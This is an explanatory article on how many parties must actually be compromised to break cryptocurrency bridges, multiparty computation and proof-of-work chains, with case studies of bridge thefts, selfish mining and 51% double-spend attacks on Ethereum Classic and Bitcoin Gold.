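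Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so an attacker who took over the company should still have been one signature short. Ronin's postmortem, *Back to Building*, traces the fifth signature to November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users. It asked the Axie DAO, a separate body that ran another validator, to help distribute free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

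The attacker compromised a Sky Mavis employee through a targeted phishing message, then broke into the company's systems and reached its four validators. The attacker obtained a fifth signature, the Axie DAO's, through a company server that handled free transactions. A theft was supposed to require five validators from at least two organizations, but Sky Mavis's systems had been able to produce a majority of the signatures for about four months.

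The threshold was low to preserve liveness. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis chose five signatures because some validators had fallen behind the chain or become stuck. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. The same attacker would then have needed three more signatures, but two stalled validators could stop the bridge.

Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause and set a target of 21, with more than 100 as a long-term goal. Adding validators helps only if other organizations run the new ones and nobody else can sign for them. If one company ran 60 out of 100 validators, an attacker who broke into it would still control a majority.

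### Kelp DAO: genuine keys and false data

On April 18, 2026, an attacker stole tokens worth about $292 million from the bridge of Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. The bridge used LayerZero, a messaging protocol that lets each application decide how many verifiers must confirm a message from another blockchain. Kelp required only one, which the company LayerZero Labs operated. According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), Kelp had previously required confirmation from two out of two verifiers.

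The single verifier was itself a multi-signature committee, but LayerZero Labs held all of its keys. The attacker did not steal any of them. On March 6 the attacker tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into downloading malicious code, which harvested the developer's login sessions. The attacker used these to enter the company's cloud systems and alter two servers that supplied the verifier with data about the other blockchain. On the day of the theft, the attacker flooded outside data providers with traffic until the verifier relied on the two altered servers alone. Those servers reported a transaction that had never taken place, and the committee signed to confirm it.

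Requiring more signatures from this committee would not have helped, because every signer depended on the same false data. The second altered server did not provide a check on the first, because the attacker reached both through one developer's login sessions. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, described the two servers as independent nodes on separate clusters with no direct connection.

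LayerZero and Kelp blamed each other for the single verifier. LayerZero said that Kelp had ignored its advice to use several. Kelp replied that one verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). Kelp also cited an analysis that found the same setup in 47% of about 2,665 LayerZero applications, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. Three weeks after the theft, LayerZero conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026).

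LayerZero Labs now refuses to be the only required verifier and plans to require three by default, all of which must agree. A second verifier would have blocked the forged message if it had read the other blockchain through servers that the attacker did not control. LayerZero Labs therefore now also requires its own verifier to compare several data sources from different providers, hosting environments and regions.

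### Counting organizations instead of keys

The number of keys needed is an upper limit on the number of people or organizations that an attacker has to compromise. To find the real number, an auditor can group the keys by who can use them, then add up the largest groups until they reach the threshold. For Ronin this gives four keys plus one, or two organizations, but the leftover permission merges the two groups and reduces the number to one. For Kelp, the auditor must also group the signers by where they get their information.

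| System | Method | Approval needed on paper | Enough for a theft in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multichain | Threshold signing | A set number of nodes | One person's cloud account |
| Ronin | Multi-signature | Five of nine validators | One company, entered through one employee |
| Kelp DAO | Multi-signature within one verifier | One verifier with a committee of signers | One company, entered through one developer, and an attack on outside data providers |
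| Drift | Multi-signature | Two of five council members | Two deceived council members |

Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026. According to BlockSec (2026), the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of its security council to sign malicious transactions in advance. The rules required only two signatures, so the three honest members, though a majority, could not prevent the theft by withholding theirs. Giving the keys to different people also did not protect against a deception that worked on more than one of them.

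### The Danish sugar-beet auction

A committee is more credibly separate when its members have reason to keep secrets from one another. In January 2008, Danish farmers traded the rights to grow sugar beets in an auction that *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009) describes as the first large-scale practical use of secure computation. Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auction set the price where total demand equaled total supply.

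Farmers were reluctant to show their bids to Danisco, the company that processed the beets, because the bids revealed their productivity and financial position. Danisco would not let the growers' association, DKS, run the auction alone, because the growing contracts could secure farmers' debts to Danisco. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* explains that an outside consultant would have been very expensive. Danisco, DKS and the SIMAP research project therefore ran the auction together, using three servers and Shamir's secret sharing. The servers found the price from some 2,400 bids without decrypting them, and the organizers then decrypted only the price and the list of buyers and sellers, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008).

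Two of the three organizations would have had to combine their shares to read the bids, so here the nominal threshold was also the number of organizations that had to collude. Danisco and DKS had opposed interests, which made a deal between them unlikely but did nothing to prevent either from making a deal with SIMAP. A farmer who feared Danisco was therefore relying largely on the integrity of SIMAP's researchers.

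SIMAP ran one of the three servers and also supplied the technology, and Danisco helped develop the application. A hidden flaw in the software might therefore have exposed all three servers even if their owners did not collude. The designers also assumed that all three parties would follow the protocol, so a single organization that broke the rules could have distorted the price.

### Breaches that nobody sees

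Two of the auctioneers could have pooled their shares without leaving any trace in the protocol. Stolen coins are easier to notice, but detecting the theft can still take time. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and learned of the Ronin theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. In the Kelp case, the altered servers gave correct answers to LayerZero Labs' monitoring tools and false ones only to the verifier.

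THORChain, a network for trading coins across blockchains, lost about $10.7 million from one of five vaults on May 15, 2026, by its own estimate. Its node operators used threshold signing, in which each held a share of the key. An operator who had joined two days earlier exploited a combination of flaws in the signing software that let failed attempts reveal parts of the other operators' shares. After 864 failures, the attacker had the complete key and could sign alone. According to THORChain's later report, the failures looked like ordinary technical trouble until the coins moved. Automatic checks detected the missing money within minutes, but the key had already leaked. Those checks would not have detected the leak of a key that protected private data, because no money would have gone missing.

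A clean record is stronger evidence that nothing leaked when people would be more likely to notice a leak. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a committee's secrets have leaked. If people would notice 99% of such leaks, the absence of any report lowers the estimate to about 0.25%. If they would notice only 10%, the estimate falls only to about 18%. A leaked bid is closer to the second case, since Danisco could have used it in negotiations with a farmer who never learned why the company bargained so hard.

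## Proof of work: why half of the computing power, and when less is enough

A thief with five of Ronin's nine keys could take the coins at once, but a vote by hash power takes longer and is never completely final. Miners vote for a block by building on it, and the longest chain counts as the true ledger, but another chain can overtake it later. "Longest" is shorthand, since computers actually compare the work behind each chain, which usually gives the same answer (Eyal and Sirer, 2013, *Majority is not Enough*).

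### The race between two chains

Nakamoto analyzed a double-spend as a race between the public chain, which contains the payment to the merchant, and the attacker's secret branch. The attacker has a share *q* of the hash power, and the honest miners have the remaining *p* = 1 − *q*. The attacker finds the next block with probability *q*, regardless of who found the last one, because failed attempts do not bring a miner any closer to a solution.

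Let *c* be the chance that an attacker who is one block behind ever draws level. With probability *q*, the attacker finds the next block and draws level immediately. With probability *p*, the honest miners find it, leaving the attacker two blocks behind. The attacker must then make up one block twice, which has probability *c*². Therefore *c* = *q* + *pc*², which has two solutions, 1 and *q*/*p*. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, then *c* = 1 and the attacker always catches up eventually. If *q* is smaller than *p*, then *c* = *q*/*p*.

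An attacker who is *z* blocks behind has to make up one block *z* times, so the chance of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)ᶻ, where *q* is the attacker's share of the hash power and *p* is the honest miners' share. From six blocks behind, an attacker with 40% of the hash power has a chance of (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%. An attacker with 10% has a chance of about one in 530,000.

However, the attacker has been mining while the merchant waited, so the gap is usually smaller than the number of blocks the merchant has seen. Nakamoto assumes that the honest miners found their *z* blocks in the average time. The attacker has then found *zq*/*p* blocks on average, which is four if *q* is 40% and *z* is six. The actual number varies around this average according to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. For each possible number, the merchant's risk is its probability times the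 chance of catching up from there:

| Blocks the attacker has found | Probability | Chance of catching up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 19.8% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 29.6% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 44.4% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 66.7% | 10.4% |
| 6 or more | 21.5% | 100% | 21.5% |

Before rounding, the products add up to 50.4%, so an attacker with well under half of the hash power has about an even chance of reversing a payment six blocks deep.

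Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double spend races*, corrected Nakamoto's assumption about the average time. Honest miners sometimes take longer, which gives the attacker more time to mine. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, had already worked with the exact distribution. The correction makes little difference after one block, but a large one after ten:

| Attacker's share | Blocks waited | Nakamoto's formula | Exact chance of success |
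|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.091% | 0.178% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.00012% | 0.00079% |
| 30% | 5 | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 10 | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 20 | 0.25% | 0.87% |
| 40% | 6 | 50.4% | 49.3% |

To keep the risk below 0.1%, a merchant must wait for 6 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the hash power, 32 at 30%, 133 at 40% and 539 at 45%. Nakamoto's figures were 5, 24, 89 and 340. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that miners find a block every ten minutes on average. At that pace, 133 blocks take about 22 hours and 539 take almost four days.

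The often-cited advice to wait for six blocks assumes that no attacker has more than 10% of the hash power and that a risk of 0.1% is acceptable. Rosenfeld calls both figures arbitrary. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco suggest that the merchant also check how long the blocks took. If an attacker has 10% of the hash power, the honest miners need about 67 minutes on average to find six blocks. If they took twice as long, the attacker's chance of success under the formula would be about 0.4% instead of 0.06%.

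Security therefore weakens gradually as the attacker's share approaches one half, and at one half waiting stops helping. An attacker with a small majority can still take a long time to catch up. The attacker gains *q* − *p* blocks on average for every block either side finds. From six blocks behind, an attacker with 51% needs about 300 blocks to draw level, or 50 hours at the normal pace. An attacker with 60% needs about 30 blocks, or five hours. The difference matters to anyone who rents hash power by the hour.

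### What a majority miner can and cannot do

A miner with more than half of the hash power can reverse its own payments however long the merchants wait. Rosenfeld points out that this costs the miner nothing beyond running the machines, since its blocks end up in the ledger and earn their usual rewards.

A majority miner can also collect all the rewards by ignoring everyone else's blocks, because its own branch eventually outgrows any other. The other miners then earn nothing and have reason to quit, which makes the majority easier to keep. The majority can censor a payment by refusing to build on any block that contains it. Other miners who include the payment lose their blocks, so they have reason to leave it out too.

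A majority attacker still cannot take a stranger's coins or create extra ones, because computers that check every block reject forged signatures and other invalid payments. But Nakamoto also described a lighter method for users with little storage, who download only short summaries of the blocks and trust that the chain with the most work is valid. The attacker can deceive these users with made-up payments for as long as the attacker's chain stays ahead.

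A reorganization can also remove bystanders' payments from the ledger along with the discarded blocks, and the majority can refuse to include those payments again. The coins then stay with the sender, and a merchant who has already delivered the goods is not paid.

### From one attack to a proof

Nakamoto considered only the secret branch. An attacker could also time the release of blocks so that honest miners split between two branches and compete with each other. *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024; first version 2015) gave the first formal treatment that allows for such attacks. It assumes a fixed number of equally powerful participants, some of whom an adversary controls.

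They proved that if honest participants remove the last few blocks from their copies of the chain, the remaining blocks almost certainly agree. The chance of disagreement falls exponentially with the number of blocks removed. They also proved that the chain keeps growing and that some of its blocks come from honest miners. Together, these properties give the ledger safety and liveness.

Honest miners' share of the blocks can be much smaller than their share of the hash power. Suppose that miners find 100 blocks, and an attacker with 40% of the hash power finds 40 of them. With good timing and fast connections, the attacker can use each of its blocks to displace one of the 60 honest blocks. The chain then contains 40 blocks from the attacker and only 20 from honest miners, so the attacker has two thirds of the blocks. In general, an attacker with a share *q* of the hash power can get up to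 *q*/*p* of the blocks, where *p* = 1 − *q*. This is less than 100% as long as *q* is below one half, so honest miners still get some blocks into the chain, and these can include payments that the attacker wants to censor.

That is enough for a ledger, but not for a protocol that counts each block as a vote. An attacker with more than a third of the hash power could supply most of the blocks and win. Garay and colleagues proved that such a protocol works if the attacker has less than a third. They raised the limit to one half by attaching separate work to each vote. The ledger then only has to record the votes, and honest votes can be in the majority even if most blocks come from the attacker.

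The limit of one half in these proofs also depends on messages travelling much faster than miners find blocks. Garay and colleagues see this as some justification for Bitcoin's slow pace, since a new block spreads within seconds and the next one takes ten minutes on average. They warn that an honest majority may not be enough for currencies with much faster blocks.

### How slow messages lower the limit

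Other honest miners keep working on the old chain until a new block reaches them. If one of them finds a block before then, that block competes with the new one instead of extending it, so the chain does not grow. The analysis assumes that the attacker's machines communicate instantly, so the attacker wastes no work this way.

Let *h* be the number of blocks that honest miners find per second, and *D* the longest delay in seconds before a block reaches all of them. In the worst case, every block takes the full time *D* to arrive, and any blocks that honest miners find during this time are wasted. They then need another 1/*h* seconds on average to find a block that extends the chain. The honest chain therefore grows by one block every *D* + 1/*h* seconds, a rate of *h*/(1 + *hD*). The attacker wins the race by finding blocks faster than this.

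*Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins* (Dembo, Tse and colleagues, 2020) and *Tight Consistency Bounds for Bitcoin* (Gaži, Kiayias and Russell, 2020) independently proved that this rate is the exact limit. An attacker who finds blocks faster than this can succeed with Nakamoto's simple secret branch. If the attacker is slower, the chance of success falls exponentially as more blocks are added after the payment, whatever the strategy.

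With a delay of ten seconds, the formula gives these limits:

| Average time between blocks | Share of hash power the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 49.8% |
| 1 minute | 47.9% |
| 15 seconds | 41.9% |
| 10 seconds | 38.2% |

With fifteen-second blocks, honest miners with 58.1% of the hash power find a block every 15/0.581 = 25.8 seconds on average. The ten-second delay means their chain takes 35.8 seconds to grow by one block. An attacker with the other 41.9% finds a block every 15/0.419 = 35.8 seconds, so the two chains grow at the same rate. With ten-minute blocks, the honest miners take about 1,195 seconds to find a block, so a ten-second delay barely slows their chain.

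Earlier proofs guaranteed much less for fast chains. The best earlier bound that Gaži and colleagues cite counts an honest block only if no other honest miner finds one within the delay before or after it. For fifteen-second blocks, it guarantees security only if the attacker has less than about 27.6% of the computing power. This left open whether a better attack could succeed with a share between 27.6% and 41.9%.

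Dembo and colleagues ruled this out by treating any attack as a set of races. They divide the blocks into groups, each with one honest block and the attacker's blocks that branch off from it. None of these branches can grow faster than the secret branch in Nakamoto's attack. If that branch grows too slowly for the attack to succeed, some honest blocks must appear that none of the attacker's earlier branches will ever overtake. Dembo and colleagues call these Nakamoto blocks. Everything up to a Nakamoto block is permanent, although nobody can tell at the time which blocks they are. *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol* (2026) uses the same idea for networks whose delays may be very long.

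Gaži and colleagues gave their attacker an unrealistic advantage, advance knowledge of when each side would find its blocks. The limit did not change.

Real networks may be safer than the formula suggests, because most blocks arrive sooner than the slowest one. *The Longest-Chain Protocol Under Random Delays* (2021) makes this case with a model in which delays vary. The formula also assumes that honest hash power is spread over many small miners. A large mining pool learns of its own blocks immediately, so a chain with a few big honest pools wastes less work because of delay than one with thousands of independent miners.

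### Selfish mining

None of these proofs shows that following the rules is in a miner's interest. Nakamoto expected even a majority miner to earn more by following them. Eyal and Sirer showed that a minority can earn more than its share by breaking one rule, the requirement to publish a new block immediately.

Their strategy, *selfish mining*, makes other miners waste more work than the selfish miner does. The selfish miner is typically a mining pool, a group that combines its hash power and shares the income. It proceeds as follows:

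1. When the pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts working on the next one. The other miners continue on the public chain.
2. If the others find a block before the pool has a second one, the pool publishes its block at once. Two branches of equal length now compete, and the next block decides between them.
3. If the pool finds a second block first, it is two blocks ahead and keeps mining in secret. It can release old blocks one at a time as the others find theirs.
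4. When its lead falls to one block, the pool publishes everything it has left. Its branch is longer, so all miners switch to it, and the blocks that the others found in the meantime drop out of the ledger.

The pool risks losing a block only in step 2. How often it loses one depends on *g*, the fraction of honest hash power that works on the pool's block during a tie. Honest miners work on the block that reached them first, so *g* depends on how quickly each block spreads.

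Suppose the pool has 40% of the hash power and always loses the race to spread its block, so *g* is zero. In 100 rounds, each beginning with everyone on the same chain, the pool finds the first block about 40 times. In 24 of these rounds the others find the next block, creating a tie. The others win 14.4 of the ties and the pool wins 9.6, and each tie costs the losing side one block.

In the other 16 rounds, the pool gets two blocks ahead. Its lead then shrinks by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for each new block, so it takes an average of five blocks to fall by one. The others find three of the five and lose them all. Over the 100 rounds, the pool finds 97.6 blocks and loses 14.4, while the others find 146.4 and lose 57.6. The pool is left with 83.2 of the 172 blocks in the chain, or 48.4%, compared with the 40% it would have had with honest mining.

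Selfish mining pays if the pool loses a smaller fraction of its blocks than the others lose of theirs. When the pool has a share *q* and the others have *p*, the average losses per round are:

- for the pool, *qp*²(1 − *g*), from ties in which the others extend their own block;
- for the others, *qp*(*q* + *gp*) from the remaining ties, plus *q*²*p*/(*p* − *q*) from rounds in which the pool gets two blocks ahead.

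Dividing the pool's losses by *q* and the others' by *p* makes them comparable. If *g* is zero, selfish mining is profitable when *p*² is less than *q*² + *q*²/(*p* − *q*). Since *p* and *q* add up to one, *p*² − *q*² equals *p* − *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)² < *q*². So *p* − *q* must be less than *q*, which means *q* must be more than one third. The same calculation for any *g* gives Eyal and Sirer's condition that *q* must be more than (1 − *g*)/(3 − 2*g*).

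| Honest hash power that follows the pool in a tie (*g*) | Share above which selfish mining pays |
|---|---|
| None | One third |
| Half | One quarter |
| All | Zero |

A pool could push *g* close to one with a Sybil attack. It would connect many non-mining computers to the network to listen for new blocks. When another miner publishes a block, these computers withhold it and spread the pool's block instead. Proof of work prevents fake participants from adding weight to a branch, but they can still influence which branch real miners see first.

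Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners who see two branches of equal length choose between them at random. This sets *g* to one half whatever the pool does, and raises the threshold to one quarter. Any miner can adopt the change without waiting for the others.

### Better strategies and smaller thresholds

Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, used a computer to find the strategy that earns the pool the largest share of the blocks. The best strategies resemble Eyal and Sirer's, but the pool sometimes keeps working on its own branch after falling behind, to try to catch up. Using such a strategy, a pool with exactly one third of the hash power earns 33.7% of the blocks, slightly more than its share, even if it loses every race to spread its block.

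Eyal and Sirer's proposed rule of choosing at random was also weaker than they had thought. Under the existing rule, a pool can create an effective tie only if it has a block ready when the others publish theirs. Under the random rule, it can publish a matching block later and still get half of the honest miners to mine on it. This lowers the threshold from 25% to 23.21%.

If blocks take time to spread, no threshold remains. Delays cause accidental forks, and a miner may occasionally find that it has built several blocks on the losing branch. The rules require it to abandon them, but if it has enough rewards at stake, it does better to keep extending that branch for a while. Sapirshtein and colleagues proved that miners of every size can gain by breaking the rules in such cases. They did not calculate how much, and for a small miner the opportunity would be extremely rare.

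Selfish mining also makes double-spending cheaper. A failed double-spend normally costs the attacker the rewards for the blocks on the abandoned branch. If withholding blocks is at least as profitable as honest mining, that cost disappears. The attacker can then regularly make ordinary payments in public and include conflicting ones in its secret blocks. Most attempts will fail, but Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that one must eventually succeed.

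None of this contradicts the proofs. Gaži and colleagues note that their result still holds if selfish miners count as adversarial, so a ledger with one selfish pool of 30% still has an honest majority. But the limit of one half protects users only if the other 70% keep following the rules when breaking them would pay better. Eyal and Sirer predicted that miners would instead join a selfish pool above the threshold until it had a majority. Each member of such a pool earns more as it grows, so outsiders want to join and members want to accept them.

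### Delayed profits and visible traces

Selfish mining loses money at first because it wastes some of the pool's own blocks. The pool with 40% of the computing power finds 97.6 blocks in 100 rounds but keeps only 83.2, so its income falls by about 15%. Its income recovers only after Bitcoin makes the puzzle easier in response to the chain's slower growth.

Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, normally about every two weeks. If the pool starts just after an adjustment, the chain grows at about 70% of its usual speed, and the next adjustment comes after about 20 days. By then the pool has earned about 169 fewer block rewards than it would have by mining honestly. It needs roughly another two weeks at the lower difficulty to make up the loss. This calculation assumes that the other miners neither leave nor add machines and the coin's price stays the same.

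A pool that expects to mine for years may accept a month of losses. The delay better deters someone who rents hash power for a few days, and it gives other people time to react.

Other miners would probably notice that something was wrong. In 2013, Eyal and Sirer put the normal rate of accidental forks at about one in every 60 blocks, whereas in the example where the pool has 40% of the computing power, nearly 30% of all blocks would drop out of the chain. Identifying the pool responsible is harder, because it can publish its blocks from different internet addresses and collect the rewards at different Bitcoin addresses. Other miners could join the pool to reveal its secret blocks, but its managers could show different blocks to different members and expel whoever leaked them.

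Eyal and Sirer urged miners to leave any pool above the threshold, which requires miners to put the health of the currency ahead of a steadier or larger income. The best-documented attempt at selfish mining was by the Qubic network against the cryptocurrency Monero in 2025. Outsiders detected the withheld blocks, and Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that Qubic earned no more in mining rewards than it would have by mining honestly.

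## Attacks on live coins: rented majorities and a claimed one

Nakamoto's argument that a majority miner earns more by mining honestly applies best to someone who has bought machines and plans to use them for years. An attacker who rents a majority of the mining power for half a day has much less to lose. On some smaller coins, attackers have reversed payments thousands of blocks deep.

### A double-spend hour by hour

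The usual victim is an exchange, a company where customers deposit one currency, trade it for another and withdraw the proceeds. Exchanges accept large deposits from strangers, and a customer who has withdrawn bitcoin or dollars keeps them even if the deposit later disappears.

On July 31, 2020, an attacker exploited this at OKEx, an exchange that traded the coins of Ethereum Classic (ETC), a small blockchain that split from Ethereum in 2016. *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, by the data company Bitquery, reconstructs the theft from copies of the original ETC chain and the attacker's version. Bitquery had both because a software bug stopped it from switching to the attacker's chain.

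1. The attacker opened five accounts at OKEx and deposited 68,230 coins of another currency, Zcash, according to OKEx (2020). After trading them for ETC, the attacker withdrew about 807,000 ETC to private wallets between July 29 and 31.
2. At 16:36 UTC on July 31, the attacker began mining a secret branch with rented hash power. Its early blocks contained transfers of the 807,000 ETC to other wallets that the attacker controlled.
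3. Between 18:00 and 02:50, the attacker sent the same coins back to OKEx on the public chain, in small amounts and through intermediate wallets. OKEx credited the deposits.
4. The attacker then had several hours to trade the balance for other currencies and withdraw them.
5. At 04:53 on August 1, the attacker published the secret branch. It had more work behind it than the public chain, so the other miners switched to it. The deposits vanished from the ledger, and the coins were back with the attacker.

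The hash power cost about $192,000, and the double-spent coins were worth $5.6 million. CoinDesk reported that OKEx reimbursed its customers in full at its own expense.

The first explanation, given by the head of the development company ETC Labs in The Block's *Ethereum Classic experiences 3,693 block-long reorg* (2020), was that a miner had lost its internet connection and kept mining. A disconnected miner, like an attacker, would have built a long branch that nobody else could see, and this branch contained only 11 transactions. Bitquery could rule out an accident only by comparing those transactions with the deposits on the abandoned chain.

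### Where the hash power comes from

A machine that can run a coin's puzzle algorithm can mine any other coin that uses the same algorithm. Ethereum Classic shared its algorithm with Ethereum, which had about 22 times as much hash power in January 2019, according to BreakerMag's *The Ethereum Classic 51% Attack Is the Height of Crypto-Irony*. If 5% of Ethereum's hash power had moved to a secret branch of Ethereum Classic, it would have outpaced all of the smaller coin's honest miners.

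An attacker doesn't have to own any of these machines, because owners rent out their hash power on NiceHash, an online marketplace. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *51% Attacks* points out that a renter pays only for the hours of the attack and has no stake in what the machines earn afterwards.

The supply of rentable hash power, relative to a coin's own, varies enormously from coin to coin. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, report that in February 2020 NiceHash had hash power for rent equal to 0.5% of Bitcoin's and 2% of Ethereum's. For Expanse, a very small coin, it regularly had 70 times the whole network's hash power. If Ethereum was still 22 times the size of Ethereum Classic, the 2% would have equaled about 44% of Ethereum Classic's hash power. An attacker needed more than 100%, which may be why the one who robbed OKEx offered twice the usual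 price.

Hash power can also move without a marketplace. Moroz and colleagues calculate that one large Bitcoin mining pool, by switching its machines to Bitcoin Cash, could have supplied more than three times that coin's entire hash power. Users of a small coin therefore depend on the owners of compatible machines in use elsewhere, as well as on an honest majority of the coin's current miners.

### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

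Bitcoin Gold (BTG), which split off from Bitcoin in 2017, and Ethereum Classic suffered the best-documented series of attacks:

| Attack | Depth of reorganization | Double-spent | Who lost the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 16–19, 2018 | – | About $17.5 million | The exchange Bittrex |
| Ethereum Classic, January 5–8, 2019 | More than 100 blocks | $1.1 million | The exchange Bitrue |
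| Bitcoin Gold, January 23–24, 2020 | About 15 blocks, twice | About $70,000 | Unknown |
| Bitcoin Gold, February 8–11, 2020 | Eight reorganizations | About $120,000 | Unknown |
| Bitcoin Gold, July 10, 2020 | More than 1,300 blocks, but the attack failed | Nothing | Nobody |
| Ethereum Classic, August 1, 2020 | 3,693 blocks | $5.6 million | OKEx |
| Ethereum Classic, August 6, 2020 | 4,236 blocks | About $1.68 million | The exchange Bitfinex and an unidentified service |
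| Ethereum Classic, August 29, 2020 | More than 7,000 blocks | Unknown | Unknown |

During the 2018 attack, Bitcoin Gold's communications director advised exchanges to wait for more blocks before crediting deposits. A week later the developers proposed a new mining algorithm, hoping to shut out attackers who could gather hash power for the old one. Bitcoin Gold adopted the new algorithm, but the attackers of January 2020 gathered enough hash power for it too. The Next Web reported an estimate that each of their two reorganizations cost about $1,200 at NiceHash prices. One reversed $19,000 in payments and the other $53,000. Binance, a large exchange, required 12 blocks at the time, so a reorganization of about 15 blocks was just deep enough. Binance then raised its requirement to 20.

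In 2019, the exchange Coinbase detected the reorganizations on Ethereum Classic. Its estimate of the double-spent coins rose from 88,500 ETC to 219,500 ETC as it found more, according to FinTech Futures' *Ethereum Classic trading frozen due to double spend drama*. ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain* (2019) reports that the coin's developers at first disputed that it was under attack.

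The attack of August 6, 2020, began with secret mining on August 5, just over four days after the reorganization that cost OKEx its money, and used some of the same coins. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* attributes both attacks to the same miner, who tried to double-spend $3.3 million in the second. Bitquery could trace about half of that to victims, $1 million at Bitfinex and $680,000 at the other service. In the week before the third attack, ETC Labs announced a plan to defend the chain with extra mining of its own, according to CoinDesk (2020). The third attack still caused the deepest reorganization of the three, which the Ethereum Classic organization confirmed, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

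The known losses in the table total about $26 million, less than a twentieth of what one attacker took from the Ronin bridge with five stolen signatures. An attacker with enough keys can take everything a bridge holds, but a double-spender has to own the coins first and then find somebody who will pay for them.

Other coins were targets too. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative, a research group, built a system that monitors many proof-of-work coins. In 2019 and 2020 it detected more than 40 reorganizations at least six blocks deep, some of them hundreds of blocks deep. Only some of the reorganizations contained double-spends, and the group found signs of rented hash power in only some. A deep reorganization doesn't by itself prove an attack, and a 2026 reorganization of Litecoin involved no rented majority.

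The true number of attacks may well be higher than these records show. An attack cannot be detected later by observers who were not recording the chain at the time, and exchanges have reason to keep quiet about attacks because customers might think the exchanges were insolvent. Moroz and colleagues used the same system to follow 20 coins from July 2019 to February 2020 and counted 18 double-spends on four of them. Two reversed payments of $10 and $30, which suggests that attacking the smallest coins costs very little.

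### What it costs to be safe

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, argues that proof of work is an inherently expensive way to prevent such thefts. Let *p* be the payment that miners receive for each block. Anyone can start mining, so miners keep adding machines until running all of them for the time it takes to find a block costs about *p*. An attacker who wants to rewrite *k* blocks has to do as much work as the honest miners did for those blocks, at a cost of about *kp*. If a successful attack would bring in *V*, it is unprofitable only if

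*k* × *p* > *V*

In recent years Bitcoin's miners have received about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. Rewriting six blocks would cost about $1.5 million if the attacker could get the hash power at the normal price. To make a billion-dollar theft unprofitable, users could wait for 4,000 blocks, which takes four weeks. To get the same protection after only six blocks, they would have to pay miners about $167 million per block, or $24 billion a day.

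Budish argues that this expense never stops and grows in proportion to the sum at risk. A bank needs only a few guards, because the police can send reinforcements and a robber may go to prison. The same police and courts protect thousands of other banks. A blockchain has only the guards on duty at that moment, and it needs as many of them when someone buys a cup of coffee as when someone transfers a billion dollars.

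The net cost of an attack is lower than *kp* because a successful attacker also collects the block rewards. Moroz and colleagues put it at (*m* + *d*) × *kp*, where *m* is the extra price the attacker pays for hash power and *d* is the fall in the coin's value, both as fractions. The net cost is therefore zero if the attacker pays the normal price and the coin keeps its value.

The theft from OKEx roughly fits this formula. The attacker paid double the usual price, so *m* was 1, and earned about 13,000 ETC in block rewards, worth about $90,000. Under the formula, the rental should have cost twice the rewards, or $180,000, which is close to the $192,000 that Bitquery found. The coin's price did not collapse, going from about $6.90 at the time of the attack to $7.49 in mid-August, after a second attack.

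The attacker therefore spent about $100,000 net to steal $5.6 million. Each block earned a reward of about $21 but cost twice that in hash power, so OKEx would have had to hold the deposits for some 267,000 blocks, or about 40 days at 13 seconds per block, to make the attack unprofitable.

### Why Bitcoin has fared better

There is no known case of a malicious majority double-spending on Bitcoin. Moroz and colleagues found none up to February 2020, and Budish, writing in 2024, discusses why there had still been no attack. (Somebody did reverse a Bitcoin payment in 2013, but a software bug had split the chain.)

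Budish allows one exception to his argument. If mining machines have no other use and an attack destroys the coin's price, the attacker loses the value of the machines as well as the cost of running them. He estimates that this makes an attack a thousand to ten thousand times as expensive, which would raise the $1.5 million for six Bitcoin blocks to between $1.5 billion and $15 billion.

According to *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold* (Lovejoy, 2020), Bitcoin's miners have paid in advance for their specialized machines and are reluctant to rent out a significant share of the network's hash power. Bitcoin Gold is mined with graphics cards, which can mine other coins after an attack. Specialized machines also fail to protect a smaller coin that uses the same algorithm as a larger one. For example, a Bitcoin miner who wrecked Bitcoin Cash could go back to mining Bitcoin the next day.

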